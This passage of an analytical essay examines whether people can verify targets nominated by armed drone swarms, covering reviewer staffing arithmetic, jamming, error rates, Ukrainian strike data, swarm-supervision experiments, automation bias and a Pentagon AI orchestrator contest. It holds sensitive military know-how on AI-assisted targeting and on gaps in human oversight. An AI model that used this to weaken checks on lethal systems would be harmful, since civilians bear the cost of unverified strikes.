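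Neither version measures how many targets a person can verify. Fan-out treats a robot as needing no attention while it makes good progress with its task, so it would count a drone flying steadily towards a civilian lorry as needing none. The formula also assumes an operator can spread the interactions over the neglect time, but the 80 nominations share one deadline. A better autopilot raises fan-out, but a person still needs just as long to tell whether a lorry is carrying shells or bread. CETC's claim that one operator can control up to 96 drones may well be true of steering, but a buyer can't infer from it how many targets that operator could check.

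### What extra reviewers cannot fix

Reviewers can only check the data that reaches them. Verbruggen notes that swarms tend to have less bandwidth and longer delays than other systems, and that live updates from every machine in a large swarm use a lot of capacity. Suppose each check needs one megabyte of imagery and the swarm's shared link carries two megabits per second. Sending all 80 sets of images then takes 320 seconds, three times the usable window. Adding reviewers would not shorten that time, so the designer has to find more bandwidth, send lower-quality images or accept fewer nominations.

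Losing the signal can also end the window early. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before impact, according to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian report *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Russian jamming is one cause, and the drones' design is another. The Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection. Many Ukrainian drones continue towards the chosen target after losing the signal, as Russia's Molniya does.

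A reviewer's time runs out when the link to the drone fails, even if the drone is still some way from its target. If the swarm in the example loses contact 20 seconds before impact, the usable time falls from 105 seconds to 85. Each reviewer can then finish only two checks, and the force needs 40 reviewers instead of 27. Nobody knows exactly when jamming will start, so a plan that needs all the available time will sometimes fail. When it does, the way the drones handle unchecked targets matters more than the number of reviewers.

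Nominations also tend to arrive in bursts. If 80 came evenly over an hour, there would be one every 45 seconds, and a single reviewer could keep up. If all 80 come at once, that reviewer reaches the last one after 40 minutes. More reviewers help here, but only if the force keeps them idle for the rest of the hour, and a force that adopted swarms to save manpower is unlikely to do that. A staffing plan based on average workload will therefore fail when the swarm finds most of its targets together, such as in a convoy.

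The plan may change while people are checking it, because the swarm reassigns the targets of lost drones. If a quarter of the 80 entries must be checked again, reviewers must do 100 checks and the team grows to 34 people, with the extra checks all coming late in the window. Freezing the plan during review avoids this, but then the swarm can't respond to losses.

A veto can also go wrong because of its timing. Verbruggen explains that a swarm takes time to settle after a command, and a badly timed command can have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, repeatedly telling a partly scattered swarm to regroup may scatter it further. An operator sometimes gets a better result by waiting, which researchers call "neglect benevolence", but an operator with 20 seconds left to stop a strike has little time to wait. Verbruggen doubts that swarms suit time-critical decisions, which would rule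 out many military uses.

The problem that is hardest to solve by adding staff is that the drones' assignments depend on one another. If each of 200 drones can go to any of 80 targets, there are 80²⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10³⁸⁰. Software can find a workable plan without trying them all. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a control system, also called GURU, that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Reviewers see only the plan that the software proposes, and they have no practical way to tell whether another plan would have hit the same targets with less danger to civilians.

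Dividing the list among 27 people also makes it harder to notice when several strikes endanger the same block of flats, because each reviewer sees only about three targets. To look for such overlaps among all 80 strikes, one person would have to compare 3,160 pairs, which would take 53 minutes at one second per pair. Software could help a lot by flagging strikes that fall close together. But one reviewer's decision can still invalidate another's. If someone rejects target 37, the two or three drones assigned to it become free, and the software may send them to a target that a colleague approved when only one warhead was heading there.

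### How small error rates add up

Even a very accurate system will often make at least one mistake in a group of 80 decisions. If each decision has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 80 are right is 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, and the chance of at least one error is about 55%. To bring the chance of an error down to 5%, each decision would have to be right about 99.94% of the time, or wrong about once in 1,560 decisions.

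Good human checks can reduce the risk considerably. If the software wrongly nominates one target in 100 and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, the chance that at least one wrong target gets through falls to about 8%. If hurried reviewers catch only half, it is 33%. A force that meets its deadline by speeding up each check may therefore let more mistakes through than one that adds people, even though the formula gives the same result for both.

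These figures assume independent errors. If every error were shared, the swarm would get all 80 targets right in 99% of attacks and all 80 wrong in the other 1%. The chance of at least one error would fall to 1%, but the swarm would still get an average of 0.8 targets wrong per attack. A commander who is told only the chance of at least one error could easily prefer the system that occasionally gets every target wrong.

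### Volume, staffing and tempo in Ukraine

Ukraine's verified drone strikes rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to about 257,264 in October, or roughly 8,300 a day, according to defence ministry data relayed in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). "Verified" means that officials confirmed the hit afterwards, not that they verified the target beforehand. Units earn rewards for confirmed hits, so they have a reason to record every one.

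The arithmetic suggests that people could check this many decisions by hand. At 30 seconds each, 8,300 checks take 69 hours, about a day's work for nine people on eight-hour shifts. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, struck 64,807 targets in October, or one every 41 seconds on average, according to *One target down every 41 seconds* (UA.News, 2026). In theory, one reviewer at a time could keep up with the whole branch. Real checking would be harder, because strikes happen in bursts across a long front and people look at far more objects than they attack. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management software, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and that troops add over 8 million objects to its map each month.

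In September 2024, Avengers, the AI that searches DELTA's video, could identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take only 100 hours a week across an entire army. The Cipher Brief cites the 12,000 figure to argue that the volume of targets already exceeds what any operator can review. The figure doesn't prove that, although today's volume is probably higher.

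The article's evidence on staffing is stronger. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and frontline units have 50 to 60% of the people they are supposed to have. If a unit needed 27 reviewers to check the 80 targets in time but had only 14, those 14 could check 42 of them.

RUSI, a British defence research institute, points out that most cheap drones now have at least one operator each, so somebody is usually looking at each target. Ukraine is trying to have each operator control more drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a unit that has one pilot run a whole raid to save manpower, and blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026) reports hopes that a few operators could eventually control dozens or hundreds of drones. The shortage of operators makes swarms attractive, but it also means fewer people are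 available to check the targets that swarms choose.

In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American-led assistance mission for Ukraine, describes first-hand how people now check targets. An operator has 30 live video feeds on one screen. When Avengers flags a probable vehicle, a person looks at it, classifies it only as far as the evidence allows, even if that is just "car" or "unknown", and publishes it to the shared map. A strike crew with doubts can message whoever reported it. Andreasen says systems that search for, select and attack targets entirely by themselves are still uncommon. He argues strongly for buying DELTA, so he may be describing it at its best, but his account does show that people still check targets in a very fast war.

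The best-known figure for tempo, three to five minutes, comes from an officer talking about artillery. In the New York Times article *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), one battalion's chief of staff says the time from a unit reporting an enemy position to the first rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, which is based on that article, presents the figure as the time from detecting a target to striking it with a drone. Even three minutes is enough for a 30-second check of one position, whereas the swarm in the example allows two minutes for 80.

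### When there is time to check everything

A factory or an airfield will still be there next week, so a force that plans to attack one can examine it for as long as it likes. According to UA.News' *In October, Ukrainian forces struck at least 30 strategic targets in Russia* (2026), Ukraine hit at least 30 strategic targets inside Russia in October 2026, about one a day, and most were fixed sites such as arms factories, airfields and depots. At 40 hours each, examining 30 targets would take 1,200 hours, or about a month for eight analysts. A few of the targets, such as a missile launcher and parked aircraft, could have moved, so analysts would also have needed to check those again shortly before the strike.

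Time helps only if the force spends it on checking. Palantir runs the Pentagon's Maven targeting software. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the 2026 war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cut the work per target from 50–100 hours to about two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting a product, and his figures cover planning in general, so they don't show how long anyone spent verifying each target. They do suggest that a force can end up with very little time per target even when the enemy isn't making it hurry.

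A swarm's commander can reduce the number of full checks needed during an attack by having analysts examine fixed targets before launch. If 60 of the 80 targets are fixed sites that have already been examined, only 20 need a full check during the two minutes, which requires seven reviewers instead of 27. The drones must still confirm that they have found the right 60 sites, and someone must watch for people who have entered the danger area since the analysts last looked.

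## How much of a swarm a person can follow

Having enough reviewers and giving each enough time only helps if they can follow what the swarm is doing. That takes four abilities that are easy to confuse.

Suppose drone 12 is flying towards target 37, a lorry, when the enemy shoots the drone down. Noticing the change means seeing that a drone has disappeared. Knowing the swarm's state means being able to say which drones are still flying and which target each one has. Predicting means working out that drone 140 will probably take over target 37 and arrive from the other side of the street. Judging means telling whether the swarm is right to attack the lorry. An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an operator who can see every assignment on a screen may be unable to judge the attack because they don't know what the lorry is carrying.

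Of noticing, knowing, predicting and judging, only judging amounts to target verification, and it is the hardest to test. Researchers can test noticing with coloured dots and a web browser, but to test judging they need realistic targets, a known correct answer for each one, and participants similar to the people who would do the job. Swarm experiments have mostly tested the other three, and the best evidence on judging comes from experiments without a swarm.

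### Noticing a change in a moving group

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, used a very simple task to test whether people notice a change in a swarm. They recruited 34 people online for two studies and showed them seven-second clips of simulated red, blue, green and yellow drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. At the end, viewers named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

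The researchers studied how people respond when a swarm changes size between clips. In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew by two, shrank by two or stayed the same size from one clip to the next. These changes made little difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. A clip with ten drones generally felt equally hard or harder after a clip with twelve than after another with ten, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. After a clip with eight drones, it generally felt equally hard or easier.

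The second study tested 18 people on larger changes in swarm size, with swarms of 8 to 24 drones. When a swarm suddenly grew by eight drones, accuracy fell below the level for a swarm that had stayed at the new size, and when it shrank by eight, accuracy rose. The lingering workload disappeared after these larger changes. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big enough change makes people start afresh mentally.

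The samples are small, and the paper plots accuracy without reporting significance tests, so these effects are only suggestive. The largest swarm had 24 drones, about an eighth of the 200 in the example, and participants didn't have to control anything or look at a target. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a lost drone automatically, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. If the drop in accuracy is real, however, it would matter when nominations arrive in bursts, because a reviewer who has been watching a quiet screen might do worst just as 80 targets appear.

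Emergent behaviour is harder to perceive than a missing dot because it is a pattern across the group. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes a test of this kind, in which fifty people hired through Amazon's crowd-work site watched videos of a flying swarm, decided whether a fault had occurred and picked out the robots that were moving wrongly. They had to attend to speed, heading and formation. This skill is useful for a supervisor, but it has little to do with whether an attack is lawful, since a viewer looking for faulty flight would see nothing wrong with a swarm flying in perfect formation towards a school bus.

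### Knowing what state the swarm is in

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, built a framework for measuring it while people guide a swarm. Their operators used a tablet to steer simple robots towards a single target and marked hazards that the robots had no data on. The framework draws on two established methods. In one, the experimenter interrupts the task to ask factual questions, such as where the robots are. In the other, people rate their own awareness. A force testing its operators should prefer the factual questions, because people can overestimate their own awareness.

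The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its final exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its question with an emphatic yes. A single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles, and simulated ones took the total past 100. Two commanders shared the work on the day with the most physical vehicles, 140.

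The team estimated the commander's workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that captured speech, and a meter that measured noise. Every five seconds, software used the readings to estimate mental, physical, hearing and speaking load, then combined these estimates with a figure for visual load into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

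Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that threshold, which is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours of readings. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the estimates in the normal range instead of the total.) Overload occurred in eight of the shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

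For someone with a two-minute decision window, the timing of overload matters more than the average. The longest spell of overload would have filled that window twice. The timing also suggests that overload comes from struggling to know the swarm's state. On the day official visitors came to watch, the highest score of the whole exercise came seven minutes into the shift. The commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether others were returning because they had finished their tasks or because of the game's simulated hazards. The longest overload of that shift came while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

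The four-minute spell happened the next day, when the mobile network kept failing and the team was restarting with only 30 simulated vehicles. A bad link may therefore burden a commander more than a large swarm does. One commander recalled still issuing orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." Half a minute is a quarter of the decision window in the invented example.

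The workload scores are rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual load from an older model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap for target checks, which mostly involve looking at images. The noise meter kept failing, and stress seems to have raised the commanders' heart rates and inflated their physical load scores. The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3%. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for hours every week, so the exercise is evidence of what two experts could do.

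### Why running plays is not checking targets

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback. The commander picks a "play" and can make small adjustments, but does not drive each vehicle. For example, if the play is to survey a building, software chooses nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle plans its own route. The team also prepared mission plans in advance so the commander could launch dozens of vehicles with a few signals.

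One person could direct so many machines because the software chose which vehicles to use. The commanders lost this advantage when they could not rely on the software and had to pick vehicles individually. One said they were then "stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything at a higher level.

The DARPA exercise contained almost nothing a commander could have verified. Printed square codes represented civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and high-value targets, because the vehicles' cameras could read them easily. Software looked up each code in a table and triggered the matching response. Because each code had a fixed meaning, nobody had to consider whether a person marked as a hostile fighter was a farmer with a shovel or had just surrendered.

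Adams and colleagues used the codes so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarm larger. They expect that software recognising real objects would make more errors and might increase the commander's workload. The programme had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. The researchers think even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload.

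Plays could still help with verification, since a commander who spends less effort on steering has more attention left for checking targets. But OFFSET did not measure how much attention was left or what a person could do with it. With a play such as "attack the howitzers in this district", a commander could launch all 200 drones and have a comfortable workload score while the swarm attacked 80 wrong targets.

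### Predicting the swarm, and when to leave it alone

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced the term neglect benevolence for the benefit of letting a swarm settle before giving it another command. Suppose an operator waits w seconds before giving a command, and C(w) is the quantity they want to minimize, such as the time the mission takes. Neglect benevolence exists if C(w) is lower than C(0) for some w greater than zero.

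The same group's *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012) shows how this can happen. 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together. The operator could broadcast a direction, but each robot misread it by a random amount. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with their neighbours' until they agreed. Averaging over 16 robots with independent errors cuts a typical error to about a quarter of its size. Every new command brought the individual errors back, so the averaging had to start again.

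In one condition the researchers delayed messages by 10 seconds in each direction, so an operator waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. With the delay, operators gave fewer commands, about 18 on average instead of 28, and the swarm held together better. But they also found fewer targets, 16.7 on average against 19.9 without the delay, so the mission was less successful overall. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that waiting made the swarm more cohesive, which is narrower than the term suggests.

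The mathematical case for waiting is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the idea, proves that the effect exists for a class of linear dynamical systems and gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene. In a linear system, the rate at which each quantity changes is a weighted sum of the system's current quantities and inputs. A real swarm that loses drones, avoids obstacles and suffers jamming may not behave this way, so the proof shows that waiting can help but not how long the operator of a swarm over a real town should wait.

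In a later experiment, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people who were changing a swarm's shape could learn to approximate the best timing. Displays that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on could improve people's performance. Although people cannot readily perceive a consensus while it is forming, they may perceive it better if a designer puts the right variables on the screen.

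Apart from problems of timing, an operator can have too much influence over a swarm. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), simulated robots that choose a site much as honeybees choose a nest. An operator could attract them with a beacon. A weak beacon drew in most of the exploring robots that came near it, while a strong one also sent robots out from the base and made them ignore other sites. The researchers then simulated an operator who urged the swarm towards the best site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one.

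The weak beacon's effect faded as the swarm approached a decision, because few robots were still exploring. An operator who waited to see what the swarm would choose would then have had little power to change the choice. For armed swarms, this suggests treating steering and stopping differently. A designer could limit how far an operator can redirect the swarm but leave the command to break off at full strength, since stopping an attack does not require predicting which drone would have taken over which target.

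### Judging the swarm's choice

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Both errors are easy to make with a swarm, where a reviewer might approve a strike on a lorry because the software labelled it military, or miss the bus beside it because the software did not flag it. The opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output despite good reason to rely on it.

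Air defence crews have made fatal errors both by trusting automated systems and by rejecting them. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missiles killed three friendly aircrew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of failures in which the automated tracking and identification systems made errors and established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to trust machines less might have prevented the Patriot deaths but would not have saved the airliner's passengers.

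The Patriot operators' organisation had taught them to rely on the automatic settings, so it would be too simple to blame the accidents on their gullibility. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake belongs to the senior officers who wrote the procedures. They apply similar reasoning to Lavender, software that Israel has used in Gaza to help generate targeting recommendations. Early reports said that operators had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think that was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted.

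Experiments can study individuals apart from their organisations. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the advice was attributed to an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. However, about half of the advice, chosen at random, was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

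Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance.

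Part of the gap between the public and the cadets may reflect skill. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%, where guessing would give 50%. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their own answer. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. Those figures are probably much too high. Each cadet did five of the easier rounds, and the design gave AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the AI's correct advice and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer may show confidence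 in it rather than distrust of the AI.

A force cannot apply these error rates directly to 80 nominations, because everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, whereas a swarm's reviewer would usually see the machine's label first. Asking reviewers to classify each object before seeing the label might make them more independent, but it would take time they may not have, and the experiment did not compare the two orders. The experiment also tested only whether people act on bad advice, so it cannot show how often a reviewer would miss something the software failed to flag.

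The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count that as well-placed trust. In real life it often would be, but in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. A commander who tells reviewers that a swarm has been thoroughly tested will probably make them more willing to accept its nominations, which helps only if the test conditions resembled those in the district the drones are flying over.

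Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software gets 4 of 80 nominations wrong and alert reviewers catch 80% of those mistakes, so that 0.8 wrong targets get through on average. Now suppose a better version gets only 0.8 nominations wrong on average, but reviewers trust it more and catch just 20% of its mistakes. The software makes one-fifth as many mistakes, but the average number of wrong targets that get through falls only from 0.8 to 0.64.

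### What training, displays and abstraction have achieved

These limits may not be fixed. People learned to time their commands better in the 2015 experiment, and the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that the cadets' training made the difference. The gap could also reflect selection, since West Point chooses its students, or greater familiarity with AI, since the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and many more people had used AI by then.

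Better displays have also helped. In the experiment with delayed messages, Walker and colleagues also tried a screen that showed where each robot would be once a command had taken effect. With it, people found an average of 18.9 targets, up from 16.7, which was not significantly different from the result with no delay. The display extended each robot's current course and speed. It would show where drone 140 was heading, but not that the software was about to give it a different target. A screen for an armed swarm would also need to show likely reassignments, which is harder because they depend on which drones the enemy shoots down.

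The largest gains have come from abstraction, which lets a person command groups instead of single machines. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) cites an early study in which adding robots brought little benefit beyond about eight per person, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports earlier findings of 8 to 12. An operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when each is commanded separately, but not when one order covers a whole group. If a drone flies acceptably for ten minutes after a 30-second order, one operator can handle 21 drones by the fan-out formula. If the same order covers a group of 20, the operator can handle 21 groups, or 420 drones.

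*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites research in which an operator's workload rose with the number of aircraft, but also control methods under which workload did not change significantly with the size of the swarm. DARPA's OFFSET program tested such methods outside the laboratory.

Abstraction lowers workload partly by hiding detail that a reviewer may need. Hunt and colleagues note that heatmaps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still want to see individual robots when diagnosing faults. Someone verifying targets has a stronger reason to look at individual objects. If 20 drones are attacking one battery of howitzers in an open field, a person may be able to judge the whole attack with one careful look. If the same 20 drones are heading for 20 lorries in a town, the operator can still launch them with a single order,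 but somebody has to find out what is in each lorry.

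## Approving the plan as a whole or checking a sample

A force that cannot provide 27 reviewers can reduce the amount people must check. Software can condense the swarm's plan into a summary for a commander to approve, reviewers can check a random sample of the targets, or a second machine can examine the whole list and pass only the doubtful cases to people. Each method saves a lot of work but leaves some targets that no person has examined.

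### Approving a summarised plan

Suppose software sorts 72 of the 80 nominations into six groups of 12, such as howitzers in open fields. It lists the other eight as exceptions because the identification is uncertain or civilians are close by. For each group, the screen shows the type of target, the area, how certain the identifications are and how old the images are. A commander spends ten seconds on each group while three reviewers check the exceptions, so four people can finish within the 105 usable seconds.

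Grosvenor and colleagues recommend this kind of role for people who supervise large teams of aircraft. These supervisors would move from continuous piloting to setting the mission's intent and constraints, handling exceptions and authorising action.

A commander who reviews the whole plan may also notice duplicates and overlapping strikes that 27 separate reviewers would miss. But approving the plan does not establish that each of the 72 grouped targets is correctly labeled.

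*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an approval step built for a simulated team of three drones. An operator gives an order by voice or by marking an image, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns it into a plan. The operator can read a short summary, the model's reasoning and the code that the drones would run. The drones carry out the plan only after the operator confirms it. If the operator rejects it, the objection becomes a constraint on the next plan. Ten operators tried this system and three alternatives, in 400 trials in total. Compared with traditional command interfaces, the system cut completion time by about 64% and operators' ratings of their own workload by 43%.

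Ji and colleagues go too far when they conclude that directly running the approved code removes the risk of errors introduced by the model. This ensures only that the drones do what the operator approved. If the code specifies the wrong building and the operator reads only the summary, the operator will approve the error and the drones will fly to the wrong building.

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, in which one person supervised 40 robots dealing with fires, leaks and casualties at a chemical plant. Software checked each plan against formal rules about the order of tasks. The researchers call the operator's involvement sparse and report 77% fewer interventions than with existing methods. But the operator still made 140 inputs in 11 minutes, or one every 4.7 seconds,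 most often to identify or verify something the robots had seen. Automating the planning therefore left the operator with much of the work that target verification would require.

Formal rules can guarantee that tasks happen in the right order, but they cannot establish what is in a lorry. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that no general test reliably predicts whether a plan will stay feasible and safe while machines carry it out. Their software changed the robots' plans 17 times, about once every 39 seconds, by switching to a fallback or a better resource. At that rate, a swarm's plan would change about three times in a two-minute decision window.

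A designer therefore has to specify which changes cancel an approval. Adding an eighty-first target to a plan approved with eighty certainly should cancel it, while sending a similar drone to the same target from the same direction might not.

Preparing the summary also takes time. In the chemical-plant simulation, generating a set of subtasks took 18 seconds on average, including exchanges with the operator. If a swarm's summary took that long, 87 of the 105 seconds would remain, and each reviewer could finish two checks instead of three.

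### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The United States is paying companies to develop software for commanding whole fleets in this way. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, launched a contest worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a partner in the contest, says in the launch notice (DIU, 2026) that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why".

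That will be hard to combine with some other requirements. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the software must adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions, and must keep working when communications fail intermittently. The guidance to companies also requires a realistic display of which communications are available and what the vehicles will do by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is an excellent requirement, because an abort button that still looks active after 30 drones have lost contact would mislead the commander into thinking they could still be stopped.

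Several AI companies have limited what their technology would do in the contest:

- **OpenAI** is a partner in two of the selected bids. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.
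- **Anthropic** submitted a bid that the Pentagon did not select. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), its model Claude would have translated a commander's intent and coordinated the fleet, but would not have done autonomous targeting or made weapons decisions.
- **Google** withdrew on 11 February after its submission had succeeded. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
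- **SpaceX and xAI** are reportedly working on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The same article reports that several defence officials wanted to confine generative AI to translating commands.

Most of these details come from unnamed people and concern proposals, so they do not show what a fielded system would do. The contest's later stages include sharing target information and extend to what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination".

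A model that only translates orders can still influence which targets the swarm attacks. Suppose a commander orders an attack on the supply lorries behind a school, and the model produces a search area that also covers the lorries in front of it. The swarm could then attack lorries that the commander did not intend to target. A good safeguard would be to show the commander the translated area, target types and exclusions on a map, so the commander can correct any mistakes before the search begins.

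By November 2026 the contest had reached live testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators are considering whether each entry reduces operator workload and can integrate different vehicles. The Pentagon will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

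*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that one user was already controlling 174 air and ground vehicles in DARPA's November 2021 exercise. A light workload does not mean that anyone has verified the targets. To judge whether the orchestrator supports target verification, a buyer should ask how often its operators notice a wrong target.

### What a summary hides and who chooses

A group of 12 howitzers can have an average confidence of 94% even if the software is 98% confident about eleven of them and only 50% confident about the twelfth. Showing the lowest figure in each group would expose the weak identification, but it would not remove the ordinary risk of error. If all 72 grouped identifications are at 94% and the figures are accurate, about four of them will be wrong on average.

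Confidence figures can also be wrong, especially when the software misidentifies something unfamiliar as a familiar target. The software may put a misidentified lorry in a group with a high score and never flag it as an exception.

The list of exceptions depends on a threshold that somebody has to set. If software lists every identification below 90% confidence, lowering the threshold to 80% will shorten the list without making any identification more reliable. A force with too few reviewers has a reason to lower the threshold.

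*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) discusses the same problem in disaster response. Operators see information that software has already filtered, merged, scored and ranked, so the designers of the display affect what operators can notice. Longo also argues that early design choices can become fixed in an organisation's procedures and training. A commander may therefore rely on a threshold that an engineer chose years earlier for a demonstration.

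The 2026 strike on the school in Minab involved failures both in the information that reached decision-makers and in how they responded to it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target. Just Security traces that label to the time when the site belonged to the neighbouring naval base. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the old label remained.

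Other warnings did reach the targeting systems. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which relays CNN's reporting, says the systems marked some Iranian target records as outdated, but senior commanders approved strikes on some of those targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for expediency and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so these accounts still depend largely on unnamed officials.

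The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that military planners can choose which datasets an AI targeting platform uses. These platforms can also flag old data and prompt further checks. Whoever configures a swarm's summary has similar choices. The safest setting would keep any target with an outdated record out of the groups until someone has checked it, because a busy commander can easily ignore a small warning label.

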